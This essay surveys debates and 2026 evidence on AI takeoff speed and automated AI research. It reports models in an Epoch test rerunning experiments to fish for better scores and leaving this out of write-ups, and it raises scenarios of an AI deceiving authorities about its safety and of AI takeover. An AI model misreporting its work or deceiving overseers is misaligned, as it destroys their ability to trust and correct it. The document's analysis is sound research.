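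To see whether a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unprecedented, the research group AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that was not preceded by one taking at most four times as long. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when it had probably never before doubled within 24,000 years. Records for that earlier period are sparse, but the date fits the beginning of farming, one of the jumps in Hanson's series of growth modes. The Industrial Revolution was not a fast takeoff by this standard.

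The test has not yet been of much use as a warning. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that world output was doubling about every 25 years, which means growth of about 2.8% a year, or 12% over four years. Annual growth would have to be almost seven times as fast for output to double in four years, and by late 2026 it had come nowhere near that.

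### The slightly worse AI

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. Developers try to make AI as useful as possible, so they adopt any change that makes it much more useful as soon as they can. Investors have the same incentive. If a system able to take over the world is worth a certain sum, then it would have been worth spending half that sum six months earlier on a system that could only transform it. Christiano thought AI that could bring about 50% annual growth would probably come years before AI that could bring about 100%.

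Christiano said that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker AI would already have thrown the world into upheaval by the time the most powerful systems arrived. In a fast takeoff, the world might look much as it did in 2018 until one project suddenly gained an overwhelming advantage. A slow takeoff would give governments and safety researchers more information to work with, but it would also involve many more people and companies.

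The argument is better at establishing the order of events than the time between them. A slightly worse AI could come five years before the powerful one or five days before it. The LessWrong discussion *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple calculation to show how much the spacing matters. Suppose that AI can do everything people can, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100%, so with a little growth in human output the economy had already doubled, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grew tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling would come when it went from 12.5% to 125% of human output. The four years before that would have added only about an eighth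 to the economy, plus ordinary growth, so the takeoff would be fast even though AI output grew just as smoothly.

### Yudkowsky's reply

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on each section of Christiano's essay in an online chat, and then discussed it with Christiano. He objected to the claim that slow takeoff means impact sooner. He argued that the impact would come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later. Counting from 2021, they might therefore expect a large impact later than he did.

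Yudkowsky mainly objected that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in performance. Christiano had written that AI that was mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI that was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre AI might come only a month or an hour earlier. He returned to the example of the nuclear pile, which behaves very differently with a multiplication factor of 0.999 than with one of 1.001.

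Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Christiano thought that human ancestors had advanced so suddenly because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it passed over small changes that would have made them much better at both. AI developers, he argued, want those abilities and would make such changes early. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human brain shows that a fairly small change in design can produce a huge range of new skills. Alexander thought Christiano had shown that the comparison is only weak evidence about AI.

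Christiano's explanation weakens the comparison, but it doesn't rule out a similar leap in AI. Yudkowsky's examples have a similar weakness, because Bitcoin and AlphaGo were single products, whereas Christiano was talking about a whole industry with strong reasons to sell whatever works. Yudkowsky allowed that companies might make money from something like a superhuman translator for six months before an AI killed everyone, but he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep this from doubling the world economy. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until then.

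So the test could come out fast simply because governments and companies are slow to adopt AI, however gradually AI itself improves.

### Is output the right thing to measure?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the important date is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point might come years before economic growth speeds up. Companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors to accelerate the world economy, whereas a badly designed AI might bring about the point of no return just by convincing the authorities that its safety measures had worked, when many respected people were already saying so.

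Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by the period before the point of no return. A takeoff is slower the more that period has smaller failures to learn from, differences among the leading AIs, widespread worry, progress spread over many projects, and strange changes already under way in the world. Two scenarios show how this can conflict with Christiano's test. In the first, profitable AI has alarmed everybody and there have been plenty of warnings, but new technology takes years to spread, so growth jumps from 3% to 300% only after the point of no return. Kokotajlo would call this takeoff slow, but it is fast by Christiano's test. In the second, a government takes over the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, so Kokotajlo would call the takeoff fast. But it is too expensive to change the economy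 quickly, so a four-year doubling still comes before a one-year doubling, which makes the takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

He also offered a historical parallel. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought. His scenarios don't depend on it, because they need only a plausible delay between AI's capabilities and their economic effects. But his five criteria are much harder to score than Christiano's test, as he acknowledged, and people could argue about them even afterwards.

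### "Slow" and "smooth"

Christiano's use of "slow" also caused confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong post, complains that newcomers and policymakers would think it means there is plenty of time. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, and suggests that a smooth takeoff might on average be faster in calendar time, because AI would be helping to build better AI throughout. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson, who later modelled takeoff in detail, also considered "slow" a misnomer.

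Kokotajlo quoted Christiano as saying that a slow takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, a slow takeoff would take between 18 months and 15 years. The lower end of that range falls well within Bostrom's moderate class.

The new words have problems too. Some commenters on the post thought that "smooth" still sounded reassuring. Another pointed out that a takeoff could be smooth and very short if developers reached superintelligence just by steadily adding computing power. One thought the more useful distinction was whether a single project or many would hold the power, which is the old question of locality. Others wanted to drop the paired labels and speak of a "months-long" or "years-long" takeoff, naming the events that start and end it. One commenter preferred to measure from the moment senior government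 officials grasp what is coming to the moment a group of AIs could take over the world.

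## Automating AI research: growth models and measurements

Bostrom measured the speed of a takeoff in calendar time, and Christiano measured it by world output. Much of the work since then is about the share of AI research that AI can do and how much faster AI improves as a result.

The supposed mechanism has changed as well. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about a single program that would rewrite its own code. A large language model has little code to rewrite, because most of what it can do depends on billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on data. To get a better model, AI laboratories employ large staffs who think of changes to the training method, write the software, run experiments, interpret the results and train again. In the newer account of an intelligence explosion, many copies of an AI take over this work and build a successor. Good's argument still applies,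 with the many copies in place of a single machine.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, modelled this process in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He treated a takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the increase in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. If that were a 10,000-fold increase, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years. In the model it is shorter, because AI that already does part of the research speeds up the rest. Davidson gave roughly even odds that it would take less than three years. His model offered a way to estimate the time between the two systems, which Christiano's argument about the slightly worse AI had left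 open, but Davidson had only indirect evidence for the distance.

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues at Forethought separated the feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and data | Running experiments and training new models |
| AI-technology | Software and the design of chips | Manufacturing the new chips |
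| Full-stack | Software, chip design and the number of chips produced | Building factories and equipment |

The delays get longer down the table, from weeks or months for a training run to years for a chip factory. A software intelligence explosion could therefore be the fastest, and could happen inside one company that already owns enough chips. A full-stack explosion would need suppliers and factories in many countries. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about whether a takeoff would be local, and on this account that depends on which loop drives it. If the software loop did not produce an explosion, the slower loops still could later.

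### Returns to research

Whether software progress would speed up without more chips depends on a number called *r*. Davidson defines it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software doubles, for example, when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally capable AI. Daniel Eth and Davidson use the same parameter in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

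Suppose AI does all the research, hardware is fixed, and the first doubling of software takes 12 months. The AI workforce then doubles each time software does.

| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

When *r* is 1, cumulative research has to double for software to double, so each doubling of software needs twice as much new research as the last. The workforce has also doubled, so the time stays the same. When *r* is 2, cumulative research only has to grow by a factor of 1.41. Each doubling then needs 1.41 times as much new research as the last, and twice the workforce finishes it in 71% of the time. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much new research and takes twice as long, so software grows only linearly.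 In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is constant when *r* is 1 and falls when *r* is higher. When *r* is 0.5, it rises in proportion to intelligence, which is the case Benthall described.

So the important question is whether *r* is above 1. Davidson's estimate starts from computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. He raised this to about 4 because more efficient training also produces more capable models and because developers can improve a model further after its main training. He then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers had been making easy gains each time hardware reached a new scale. Finally, he lowered it to 1.2, assuming that returns get worse as software approaches its limits.

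His range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and if *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a log scale, there is about a 58% chance that it is above 1. The data come from human researchers in another branch of AI, and several of the adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Epoch's estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8, which would mean that progress slows down. This evidence is still better than what Yudkowsky and his readers had in 2008, when they could argue only from evolution and chipmaking.

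An *r* just above 1 would not by itself make an explosion fast. At 1.2, if the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take 10.7 and 9.5 months. The pace also depends heavily on the initial speed of AI researchers and the room left for improvement. Davidson and Houlden (2025) also estimated these two factors in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. The years of progress are at recent rates, which include the contribution from more chips.

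### The computing bottleneck

One objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million automated researchers with no more computing power than a thousand human researchers had might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If half of a project's time went on experiments that could not run any faster, even instantaneous thinking would only make the project twice as fast.

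How serious this is depends on how well research labour can substitute for experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas function, a common economic model, more of one input can partly make up for a lack of the other. If labour and experiments matter equally, a hundredfold increase in labour with fixed computing power makes research ten times as fast. In a model where the two inputs substitute poorly, extra labour soon stops helping.

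Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. This works best if small experiments are informative. If researchers can learn what they need only from experiments as large as the biggest training runs, they may use the greater efficiency to make each run bigger rather than to run more experiments.

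In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how easily labour can substitute for computing power. Labour could substitute for computing power when they counted it in the ordinary way, but both were needed when they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models it could run. The data could not show which measure was right, so the objection stands, though nobody knows how strong it is.

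People can also be a bottleneck. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that human review became the slow step when AI wrote more of the company's code.

### What AI researchers can do

By 2026, AI was doing enough research work for people to measure it. OpenAI's employees give tasks to coding agents, which are programs that write and run code on their own. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of work, such as 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25%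 for writing the code that runs finished models.

These numbers are useful because they describe real work, but OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise even with the same agents if researchers had learned to hand over only the tasks agents do well, and would understate the agents' improvement if researchers had started handing over harder tasks. The figures also don't measure how much the completed tasks helped to make a better model.

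Anthropic avoids the problem of changing tasks by giving every new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The task has a fixed goal and an automatic score. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

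Anthropic's test of judgment is harder to interpret. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice of what to do next, and asked models for a better one. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models' suggestions were improving, but the 64% applies only to moments selected because the researcher had chosen poorly.

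Two other groups gave AI a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch corrected for its slower training. Fable 5 made no useful improvement, and the full report of the same name (Owen, 2026) put its gain at 2%.

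Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. If people have to check every result carefully enough to catch such reruns, they lose part of the time that AI saves them. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still fell short of its result, so carrying out the idea was part of the difficulty.

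In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked their authors to grade the agents' answers. The agents had six days and $3,000 for running the AI models, plus separate credits for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the graders' own, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

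The graders may have been harsh, because they had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Two papers and Epoch's single training method are also tiny samples, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the failures are similar enough to be informative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports another failure from late November, when the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

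These projects tested whether AI can replace a researcher, but a feedback loop can begin before it can. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. It could not go faster until AI took over some of the last tenth, which now seems to include much of the judgment about which experiments are worth doing.

### Is AI improving faster?

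The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

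The team's main public measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speedup at a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when other companies' models were included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

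Unlike the task success rates, this measures the output of research. But readers cannot check much of the reasoning about its cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

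In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worked out how much more productive researchers would have to be for progress to double. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Her argument is roughly that if computing power and software used to contribute equally to progress, and progress doubles while computing power grows as before, software must be improving three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas example, labour must have become nine times as productive. Cotra put the figure at perhaps ten, because easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

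The answer depends heavily on the first number. With an acceleration of 1.4, the same steps give a little over three instead of nine.

In an explosion, the rate of progress also has to keep rising as the models improve, whereas a better tool could double it once and leave it there. One year of faster progress is too short to tell the two apart. Cotra partly answers this by arguing that if new ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI must keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate. That makes a sustained doubling more impressive than it looks, but it does not establish that *r* is above 1.

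Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI automation could plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks the company has passed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

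### Forecasts

Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both follow AI research closely and guessed too low, which is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously.

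Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in a debate Patel published two weeks later, "AI researchers debate what we should do next". Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, then about two years away. His median date for full automation was 2040, a decade later than the date by which Patel expected AI to match every kind of expert.

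It is uncertain how well AI's performance in mathematics predicts its performance in AI research. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on whether its proofs are right. Checking whether a research direction was a good choice takes longer, and AI did poorly at that kind of decision in the tests by Epoch, METR, and Kirgis and colleagues. But much of AI research is trying many small changes and measuring the results, which AI already does well. Anthropic argues that this work drives most progress, and that AI could therefore speed up research considerably even if people went on choosing the problems.

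### The terms in official use

Laboratories now use the old vocabulary for their own plans. Anthropic describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says "we are not there yet". In its report on OpenAI, EconoTimes explains the term more loosely, as AI helping to speed up the development of later AI systems. By that definition, it has already begun. Companies that announce progress towards recursive self-improvement do not always explain which meaning they intend. When an OpenAI post in September used the abbreviation "RSI" without spelling it out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) joked that it was "their new AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

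Good's phrase has also appeared in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Its November 2026 essay "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.
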